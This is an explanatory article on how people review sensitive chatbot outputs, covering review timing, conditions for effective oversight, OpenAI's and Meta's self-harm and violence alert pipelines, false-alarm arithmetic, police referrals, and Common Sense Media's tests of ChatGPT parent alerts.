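# Human supervision of sensitive AI answers by parents, physicians, psychologists, social workers and managers

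## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI's answers?

Human oversight of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces and step in when the output is wrong or dangerous. It matters most where mistakes do the most damage. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, suicidal thoughts and trouble at home, clinics use AI to draft replies to patients, and social workers use it to write up visits. An answer, record or score is a sensitive output if an error in it could seriously harm someone. Companies and legislators often respond to that risk by promising that a person will check the output. A reviewer is a person who does this and can change what happens next. Depending on the setting, the reviewer may be a physician, psychologist, social worker, manager, parent or employee of an AI company.

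If a fifteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that she has been hurting herself, several people might step in. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes one route, for teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, "a small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation, and if they find acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. If she is using a school laptop, monitoring software may flag the message to a school counsellor. If she already sees a psychologist, she may show them the conversation the following week. Each of these people would be supervising the chatbot in some sense, but they would see the conversation only after she had read the chatbot's reply, and at different times, with different facts and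 different powers.

### Before, during or after

In review before release, the AI drafts an answer, and nobody else sees it until a person has approved or edited it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because no answer goes out unless she acts. A physician who signs AI-drafted replies can thus stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, but a person has to attend to every message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Baum and Laux would still count a reviewer who approves everything as a gate, but not as an overseer.

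In live monitoring, the AI talks to the user directly while a person watches and can interrupt. Baum and Laux compare this to a switch, because the conversation runs on its own unless the person acts. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested live monitoring at a Boston primary-care practice with AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In each of 100 conversations, a board-certified internist watched by video call and screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The physicians were told to interrupt if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress related to the AI, a potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop, but they never had to. Immediately after each chat, the physician also had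 to correct, in conversation with the patient, anything the AI had got wrong.

This result is reassuring, within limits. If 2% of chats needed to be stopped, a run of 100 chats with no need to stop any would still occur about one time in eight. The researchers also excluded anyone under 18 and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, so the trial provides no evidence about the fifteen-year-old. In text chat, the patient sees each message at the same time as the supervisor, so the supervisor can stop the conversation but can only correct a message after the patient has seen it.

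Review after the fact starts once the conversation or record exists. The reviewer may read all conversations or records, a sample, or only those that software has flagged. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors go through records of students' chats with an AI and comment on its answers. By then a bad explanation has already misled the student who received it, so the correction mostly helps later students. Alerts, which tell a parent, counsellor or other contact that a conversation may show danger, are also a form of review after the fact. Unlike the tutors' comments, an alert may arrive while the user is still in danger, so it may prevent further harm even though the chatbot has already replied.

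Baum and Laux separate these arrangements by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, so the speed of the review doesn't matter. A manager who holds a week's AI-written letters until she has read them on Friday is reviewing before release, even though the process is slow. A reviewer who reads a flagged chat within minutes is still reviewing it after the fact.

A reviewer can also be too late to stop one message but in time to stop another. OpenAI's team reviews a conversation too late to change the chatbot's reply, but as the company describes the scheme, no alert goes to a parent until the team has looked. The team can spare a family a false alarm, but it can also wrongly withhold an alert, and then the parent never learns that there was a decision to make.

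### From output to feedback

Supervision follows the same steps whenever it takes place. The AI produces an output, a person or program selects cases for review, a reviewer judges them, someone acts, and the people who can change the system learn the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this process as a control loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then check the effect of their intervention. The paper stresses that the positions in the loop are roles, and one person may fill several. In the clinic, one physician held most of these roles, while the chatbot scheme spreads them widely.

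| Link | Chatbot with parent alerts | AMIE's supervised chats |
|---|---|---|
| Output | ChatGPT's replies to the teenager | AMIE's questions and suggested diagnoses |
| Selection | Detection software, which company staff design and tune | None; a physician watches every chat |
| Review | The company's trained team | The supervising physician |
| Action | The parent | The supervising physician, then the doctor at the appointment |
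| Feedback | Company staff who can adjust the software | The researchers, through a short survey after each chat |

Selection, the step that determines which conversations reach a reviewer, is easy to overlook because nobody sees the cases it leaves out. Even an excellent reviewer may never see the conversation that mattered. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered tests of this step, and *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) attributes the tests to the advocacy group Common Sense Media. OpenAI disputes the findings. If the detector were loosened, most of the extra alarms would be false, because real danger is rare among so many conversations.

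People who review AI answers are always at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, concludes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

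Acting on a case can mean overriding the AI or escalating the case. A reviewer overrides the AI when she decides against its output, for example by rewriting a draft or treating a conversation as urgent when the software scored it as harmless. Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person, or from one person to another with more skill or authority. The EDPS warns that a system may carry on when it meets something unusual unless it has an explicit mechanism for handing over to a person. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, requires an escalation pathway to specify what triggers it, which named people receive the case and how quickly they must respond. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it was still working out when to call emergency services if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

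The announcement also mentions no way for a parent to report a false alarm. Without such reports, the people who tune the detector can count its alerts but can't tell how many were right. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends recording and analysing every override, and including known failures in reviewers' training. It also warns that if people must frequently step in to stop a system from causing harm, its design is at fault and it should not be in use yet.

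### Four conditions for a reviewer who makes a difference

People can review an AI's answers at every step and still fail to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy to work out when a human overseer reduces risk. They concluded that an overseer must have "sufficient causal power with regard to the system and its effects", "suitable epistemic access to relevant aspects of the situation", self-control, and "fitting intentions for their role".

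Causal power is the power to change the outcome. A supervisor who can only watch lacks it, as does one who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the organisation disregards by default. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise British school grades. Ofqual set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

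A more serious and disputed example is the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the alleged shooter's account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI disputes who made the decision and why. According to its version in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company considered a referral, found no credible or imminent planning, and banned the account. The user opened a second one. If the plaintiffs are right, trained reviewers had the facts but lacked the power to act on them. If OpenAI is right, the problem may have been its threshold for calling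 the police or how it applied that threshold.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes an OpenAI feature that lets an adult name a friend for the company to alert if it finds, after human review, a serious risk of self-harm. The friend learns that the user has discussed suicide and that it would be good to check in, but OpenAI withholds the transcript to protect the user's privacy. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, and the alert may well be enough for the friend to call the user. It does not give the friend enough information to judge whether the chatbot answered badly or the software misread a joke.

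Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the reviewer can choose among the available actions and carry out the choice, which takes a working attention span. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. A company reviewer nine hours into a shift of reading about suicide could fail the same condition because of emotional strain. The EDPS checklist addresses these problems with a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and compulsory cool-down periods after emotionally demanding decisions. These measures can conflict with the need to respond quickly to danger. OpenAI aims to review alerts to friends in under an hour, which is sensible for the person at risk but hard on the reviewers whenever the queue grows.

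Fitting intentions are the least visible of the four. The reviewer has to want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due. Ill will is the obvious failure, but role conflict is probably more common. For example, a social-work manager may have to check AI-written case notes for errors and also clear the month's backlog, which grows with every error she finds. Fear can also interfere. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt they could justify the change. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege a similar failure, that concern for OpenAI's image outweighed safety, which the company's chief strategy officer calls "completely untrue".

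Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A reviewer who had no power to intervene, or no access to the facts, is therefore not morally to blame for errors she missed, even if her name is on the form. They caution against reading this as a legal test. Gaube and colleagues, looking at the same arrangement from the organisation's side, describe an illusion of control in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out are a conceptual proposal, and their paper includes no experiment measuring how much power or knowledge is enough. The wording deliberately leaves "sufficient" and "fitting" open so that each setting can define them.

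### What a reviewer has to know

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they think of it as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions. But reviewers of sensitive outputs can be competent in different things: the subject, such as medicine, suicide risk or child protection; the person concerned, including her history and usual way of talking; or how the AI tends to make mistakes.

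The knowledge a supervisor needs depends on the mistake. The EDPS recalls a symptom checker, built by Babylon Health for a service in Britain's NHS, that suggested "hysteria" to a woman with a breast lump. Any physician would catch that without knowing the woman or the software. But professional knowledge alone will not reveal a plausible but invented detail in an AI-written note about a family's history. Catching it takes somebody who knows the family, or somebody who has learned that these systems invent details and goes back to check. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. Gaube and colleagues count familiarity with a model's typical errors among the skills that oversight increasingly requires.

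The fifteen-year-old's mother knows her daughter, so she may recognise a song lyric that the software flagged as a threat, or notice that the girl has stopped eating with the family. She probably knows little about assessing suicide risk and less about chatbots. A physician knows medicine and sometimes also knows the patient. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, however, the supervising physician was never the doctor who then saw the patient, and that doctor was not necessarily the patient's regular one. The company's reviewer has some training and reads many flagged conversations, so she is well placed to learn how the detector and the chatbot tend to behave, but she knows only what the text contains about this girl.

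OpenAI's scheme involves both a reviewer and a parent, but they don't share everything they know. The reviewer sees the conversation and the mother knows her daughter, but the company gives the mother only the information it thinks she needs to keep her daughter safe. This is a fair way to protect privacy, and a teenager who expected her mother to read everything might stop typing or unlink the account (the parent would get a notice). Adding reviewers doesn't always help either. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review high-stakes decisions independently, but when Gaube and colleagues mapped the oversight of an AI hiring system, they found that having two designated overseers created a new risk because neither had a clearly defined share of the responsibility.

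## How does a sensitive conversation reach a human reviewer?

OpenAI's reviewers see only the conversations that software flags. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the fullest public account of this process and describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative to alert.

### From flag to decision

Software scans for signs that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds them, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify her trusted contact, and suggests ways she could start a conversation with the contact herself. "A small team of specially trained people" then reviews the situation. If they decide that the user's conversation with ChatGPT may indicate a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short notification. OpenAI says it tries to finish the review in under an hour.

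The warning reaches the user before any person has looked at the conversation. She can then call her friend first, which may be the best outcome available, and the company doesn't contact people behind her back. But a user whose conversation the software has misread also learns that the company may message her friend about her, even if a reviewer later dismisses the flag. Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who wants no help could do that during the review. OpenAI does not say what happens to the alert then. In describing its alerts to parents, it does not mention warning the teenager first.

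OpenAI's target of reviewing a case in under an hour applies to alerts for trusted contacts. It gives no such target for alerts to parents, and its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that these notifications "are not real-time monitoring". According to the same page, trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI notifies a parent. A parent may also get a notice if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, but the review "may differ".

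OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review of possible violence in more detail. The detection tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. Staff read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect an alarming signal without identifying the intent. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case for a deeper investigation that assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

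OpenAI does not publish its reviewers' qualifications, caseloads or error rates. "Specially trained" could describe a clinical psychologist or someone who has taken a short course. OpenAI says it trains the staff who review violence on its own policies and protocols, which is not the same as training in risk assessment. A network of more than 260 physicians informed the design of Trusted Contact, but OpenAI does not say in its announcement that any of them review cases.

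OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. The company has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 on how well its safeguards work. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not said which metrics the report will contain.

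### Why most flags are false alarms

How many flags deserve a reviewer's time depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of users in whom the danger is really present. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector catches. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine the positive predictive value, the share of flags that turn out to be real:

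positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Çelebi (2025) calculated in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that this amounts to over a million people a week. OpenAI calls the 0.15% estimate an initial analysis that may change materially.

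In this illustrative example, the base rate comes from OpenAI and the accuracy figures are invented. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are real cases. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 people flagged are real cases.

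Human review greatly increases the share of alerts that are real. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of the real cases that reach them and correctly dismiss 95% of the harmless ones. They then send alerts for 1,080 real cases and about 499 harmless ones, so 68% of alerts are real. But they send no alert for 420 of the original 1,500 people, or 28%, because the detector missed 150 of them and the reviewers dismissed the other 270.

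At five minutes per flag, the reviewers would need about 945 hours a week, which is 24 people working full time with no breaks. Flags would arrive at an average of 67 an hour, day and night. If more of them came late in the evening, the company would need extra staff at those hours to meet a one-hour target.

For 800 million users, the same calculation gives about 19,000 reviewers, too many for a small team. OpenAI's reviewers may look at self-harm flags only when there is a parent or trusted contact to alert, or its detector may flag far fewer than one in a hundred harmless users. Both are probably true, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of linked accounts or the detector's specificity.

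The 12% is probably too high in one respect, because OpenAI's 0.15% counts people whose messages contain certain indicators, while an alert is meant for a serious and current concern. If only a tenth of those users had such a concern, about 1.3% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and after human review fewer than one alert in five would be real. However, adults who name a trusted contact may be at higher risk than the average user, which would raise the figure. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, where it calls positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". It says that to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false positives, much as a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

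### Moving the threshold

A detector of this kind typically gives each conversation a score, and a person reviews those that score above a threshold the company sets. Lowering the threshold flags more real cases and more harmless ones. The table shows variations of the invented detector from the example, with the same reviewers, who recognise 80% of real cases and dismiss 95% of harmless ones.

| | Stricter threshold | Example above | Looser threshold |
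|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's sensitivity | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Detector's specificity | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| Flags per week | 2,049 | 11,335 | 51,380 |
| Flags that are real | 51% | 12% | 3% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 4 | 24 | 107 |
| Alerts for real cases | 840 | 1,080 | 1,164 |
| Alerts for harmless cases | 50 | 499 | 2,496 |
| Real cases with no alert | 660 | 420 | 336 |

Moving from the middle column to the looser one produces alerts for 84 more people in real danger, but it also requires 83 more reviewers and sends about 2,000 more false alerts. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alert does, and a parent and a privacy lawyer may well disagree about that. The table makes the looser setting look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers stay just as accurate when 97 of every 100 conversations they open are harmless.

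Reviewers also apply a threshold when they decide whether to pass on a case. When OpenAI launched parent alerts, it said it would rather raise an occasional false alarm than stay silent. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar policy for the company's chatbot, Meta AI, in which staff check every flagged chat and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Reviewers who follow such a rule will dismiss fewer real cases but pass on more harmless ones.

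Instructions to reviewers cannot recover cases that the detector never sent them. In the example, even if reviewers recognised every real case they received, 150 people would still go without an alert. OpenAI similarly acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that when ChatGPT failed to block dangerous content, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. Notifications about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT's Work or Codex tools. After a parent and teenager link their accounts, it may take a few hours before any alert can go out. OpenAI cited this delay when it disputed Common Sense Media's tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*.

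The case of the alleged Tumbler Ridge shooter shows both kinds of failure. The software flagged the first account, and people reviewed it. Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts. It discovered the second account, he wrote, only after the police had released the suspect's name, so reviewers had no chance to consider the two accounts together. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system and periodically reassess the thresholds for detecting potential violence.

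Missed cases are also much harder to count than false alarms. A company can estimate its positive predictive value by recording what reviewers conclude about each flag, but this relies on the reviewers' judgement, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to read conversations that the software did not flag. In the example, the 150 missed people are among nearly 989,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer would have to read the chats of about 6,600 people to find one of them. That would take roughly 550 hours and intrude on the privacy of thousands of people who did nothing unusual. Planting realistic test conversations takes less work, but its value depends on how closely the tests resemble what distressed people write.

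### When a company calls the police or emergency services

If the user has no linked parent or trusted contact, or the danger is to somebody else, a reviewer who finds a real case has to look beyond those contacts for someone to alert. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases" because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

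Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's referrals to the police at roughly 15 to 30 a year at that time. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI said it worried that over-enforcement would distress young people and their families when officers arrived unannounced. The company had reported a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but it did not report a Texas teenager who role-played one for hours and uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since, but that does not settle whether the company judged well or was lucky, because most people who alarm a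 reviewer will never attack anyone.

The alleged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages also fell below the threshold for alerting the authorities. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, also drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees examined the flagged messages and some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. The standard at the time was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and reviewers can easily decide that a user who never mentions a date or a target doesn't meet it.

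OpenAI has since loosened that standard. According to O'Leary, the company began revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and now accepts that a risk may be imminent even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new protocol. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that it had not, the broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI's policy on referrals has also become firmer. In August 2025 the company said that it "may" refer an imminent threat to other people, but its April 2026 policy is that it notifies law enforcement when the risk is imminent and credible.

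Referrals have risen steeply. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of over 800 a year and at least 27 times the rate that Mint reported. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, and Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier total, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals proved justified, so the increase might reflect better detection, a lower threshold, more dangerous users or some mixture.

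OpenAI's evidence that its referrals help includes the case of a Brazilian farmer whose chats over two months allegedly contained plans to murder his young son and attack the police. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI gives its own reviewers.

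At the end of October, OpenAI also announced measures that may take effect before anyone calls the police. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. It plans to tell parents if it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. ChatGPT can end a chat without a reviewer, so a false alarm directly affects the user, though losing a chat is much less harmful than a police visit.

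Other companies have published less about their criteria. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

OpenAI and Meta have moved in different directions on suicide. The only rule on notifying the police in OpenAI's April 2026 policy concerns harm to others. For users at risk of harming themselves, OpenAI relies on crisis lines, parents and, since May, trusted contacts. In July Meta said it was building the ability to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It presented this as extending its work on Facebook and Instagram, where it made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year after becoming aware of worrying posts.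 Meta's parent alerts now also cover Facebook and Messenger, and staff still check flagged chats first, according to RTV Slon's *Meta širi upozorenja roditeljima na Facebook i Messenger*, a Bosnian news report from October. Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* describes the company as intentionally vague about what triggers the alerts.

The two companies' policies differ partly over whether a chat with an AI resembles a post. Someone who posts about suicide has usually chosen an audience and may hope that one of them will act. Someone who types the same words to a chatbot may have done so because nobody else would read them, and could stop if she expected an officer at the door. But she may also have nobody else to turn to, and OpenAI's approach then leaves her with a crisis-line number that she has to call herself. Mistakes are also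 more serious when they involve the emergency services. If Meta called them at the threshold in the example, first responders would be checking on about 500 people a week who were in no danger, for every million users. Meta will presumably set the bar for an emergency call well above the bar for telling a parent, but it has not said where.

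## Can parents or chosen friends act on a chatbot's alerts?

Once a company's reviewers decide that a flagged conversation is serious, the next person to act is usually a parent, or a friend whom an adult user has named. Unlike staff at OpenAI or Meta, that person can check on the user in person. But they haven't seen the conversation, and they may never have talked to anyone about suicide.

### What a parent sees in ChatGPT

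OpenAI doesn't alert a parent unless the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. According to OpenAI's help page on the controls, a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't work, switch off features such as voice, image generation and memory, and decide whether OpenAI may use the teenager's chats to improve its models. The teenager can see these settings but can't change them. The parent can't read any of the chats, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript even after an alert.

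OpenAI's alerts to parents are on by default. They began with self-harm in September 2025, and OpenAI has since added two more subjects. In a July 2026 update to its launch post, also included in *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), OpenAI said it would tell parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, but that it did not intend these alerts for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised alerts about eating disorders. Those began only on 10 September, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a critical assessment by the advocacy group's Youth AI Safety Institute.

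ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections that OpenAI applies automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to make the chatbot safe even for families who don't use parental controls. But alerts still go only to linked parents. When Engadget asked what OpenAI would do about harmful eating-disorder conversations on an unlinked account, the company did not specify any action (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

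Either the mother or the daughter can unlink their accounts at any time. If the daughter does, her mother gets a notice but can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts. A teenager may unlink because she is planning something or because she wants privacy, so the notice is only a possible warning sign. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the daughter as 18. Both get a notice, and nobody receives alerts after that unless the daughter sets up Trusted Contact, the adult version of these alerts.

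### Meta's alerts and the friend an adult chooses

Parents of teenagers who use Meta AI know somewhat more about the background. They can see a list of up to ten topics that their teenager has raised with the chatbot in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The teenager sees the same list. The list includes topics that the chatbot declined to discuss, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). The alerts about self-harm in chats with Meta AI, which began in July, don't include the messages.

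Meta also alerts parents to repeated searches for suicide and self-harm on Instagram. In *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Meta explained that it requires a few searches within a short period before sending an alert, because too many notifications could make all of them less useful. A mother who has had three false alarms about song lyrics, for example, may not check the fourth alert until morning.

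With OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation and can withdraw later. The contact gets a short notice that self-harm has come up and a link to expert guidance on how to talk with the user about it. OpenAI acknowledges that the notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

| | ChatGPT parental alerts | Meta AI alerts | Trusted Contact |
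|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One linked parent or guardian | Parents who supervise the teenager's account | One adult whom the user names |
| Subjects | Self-harm, disordered eating, bans for violence | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Contents | Type of concern, sometimes support resources | Notice of a possible risk, advice on raising the subject | General reason, encouragement to check in, link to guidance |
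| What else the recipient sees | Account settings | General topics of the past seven days | Nothing |
| Warning to the user before the alert | None described | None described | Yes |

A chosen friend is less likely than a randomly assigned relative to be contributing to the user's distress, and the user can replace her if they fall out. But she has much less authority than a parent, and can't make a doctor's appointment for another adult or insist on staying the night. How much she can help depends on whether she sees the message, lives nearby and is willing to ask directly about suicide. OpenAI has not published figures on how many adults have named someone or how often contacts respond.

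### Do the alerts arrive?

The Youth AI Safety Institute set out to find how much a teenager has to write before a parent hears about it. Testers opened more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with no chat history, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent account before the first message. They divided the accounts evenly among four invented teenagers:

- Amara, 14, whose mother is dead, lives with an abusive father and asks for a plan to end her life.
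- Priya, 13, has a long history of self-harm and disguises her questions about it, first as a school project and then as cooking.
- Vivian, 17, wants encouragement to restrict her food after earlier residential treatment for an eating disorder, and mentions fainting.
- Elise, 16, describes a year of purging that she hides from her family.

Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the personas. The testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges onward. The parent accounts received no alerts, either within the hour or later.

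Common Sense Media also counted the alerts sent during its weeks of ordinary crisis testing. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts on 13 clinical conditions from an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent account. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of the prompts warranted crisis resources, such as a hotline number or a referral to a professional. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different 13-year-old's account, of which 251 warranted crisis resources. The parent account received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the tests on that subject. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, and OpenAI sent no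 more alerts as testers kept writing about the same subjects.

Parents would not want an email for each of the 541 prompts, so the low alert rate (two alerts, or under half a percent) matters less than whether the first alert arrives, how quickly, and whether another follows if the danger grows. On those measures, the account tested after the launch did well at first and then badly.

Alerts may also have become faster. In Common Sense Media's tests in November 2025, they took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours, and some never came, Engadget reported. OpenAI's help pages give no target for parent alerts, but Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, told Engadget that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. The only two alerts the institute has reported from after the launch both arrived within an hour of testing on their subject, but two alerts are too few to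 show much about how often OpenAI meets its target.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on the account's history and not on the severity of a single conversation. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and writes about suicide for the first time would be no better protected than the testers' new accounts. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the new accounts produced no alerts. Those accounts were also free and recently linked, while the account that received the post-launch alerts was paid and had probably been linked for longer. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

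### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI's main objection is that the controls take time to become active after linking, about three hours according to its reply to the institute. It told Engadget, for *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before then, which would make the findings inaccurate. It also suggested that a technical issue may have delayed messages, and said the tests don't reflect how the safeguards work in practice.

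The testers rechecked their accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. They stand by their interpretation. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. This doesn't answer the objection, because a fully launched feature can still be inactive on an account linked an hour ago.

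The institute has not said how many accounts were past the three-hour mark, which would help settle the argument. If there were 13 accounts and all were past it, a system that alerted parents to one such conversation in five would send no alerts only about one time in twenty, so the result would be strong evidence of a very low alert rate. If only five accounts were past it, a system that alerted parents to 45% of such conversations would send no alerts just as often. OpenAI should also be able to check its logs to see which test accounts were eligible for alerts, whether the detector flagged the conversations and what the reviewers decided.

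The delay is a serious defect for some families, even if OpenAI is right about it. A mother may well link the accounts because something frightened her that afternoon, and the first three hours could be the ones she cares about. OpenAI mentioned the requirement on its help page only after the institute had shown it a draft of the report.

The tests have other limits, most of which the institute reports itself. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers were researchers posing as teenagers. They ran some tests in July and August and others in September, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences that they attribute to the new mode. The institute did not calculate inter-rater reliability (how far its reviewers agreed), which matters for its scores of ChatGPT's replies but hardly at all for its count of emails.

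The institute takes money connected to companies it tests. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as industry-related funders, alongside philanthropies such as the Hewlett Foundation, and says it keeps complete editorial independence. Because Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors, the institute could be suspected of bias for or against OpenAI. It is also part of a campaigning organisation. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a joint California ballot measure on children and AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). The group later sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute that takes effect in July 2027 and that OpenAI endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The institute reported that ChatGPT failed tests tied to the law's requirements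 on parental alerts, crisis referrals and age checks.

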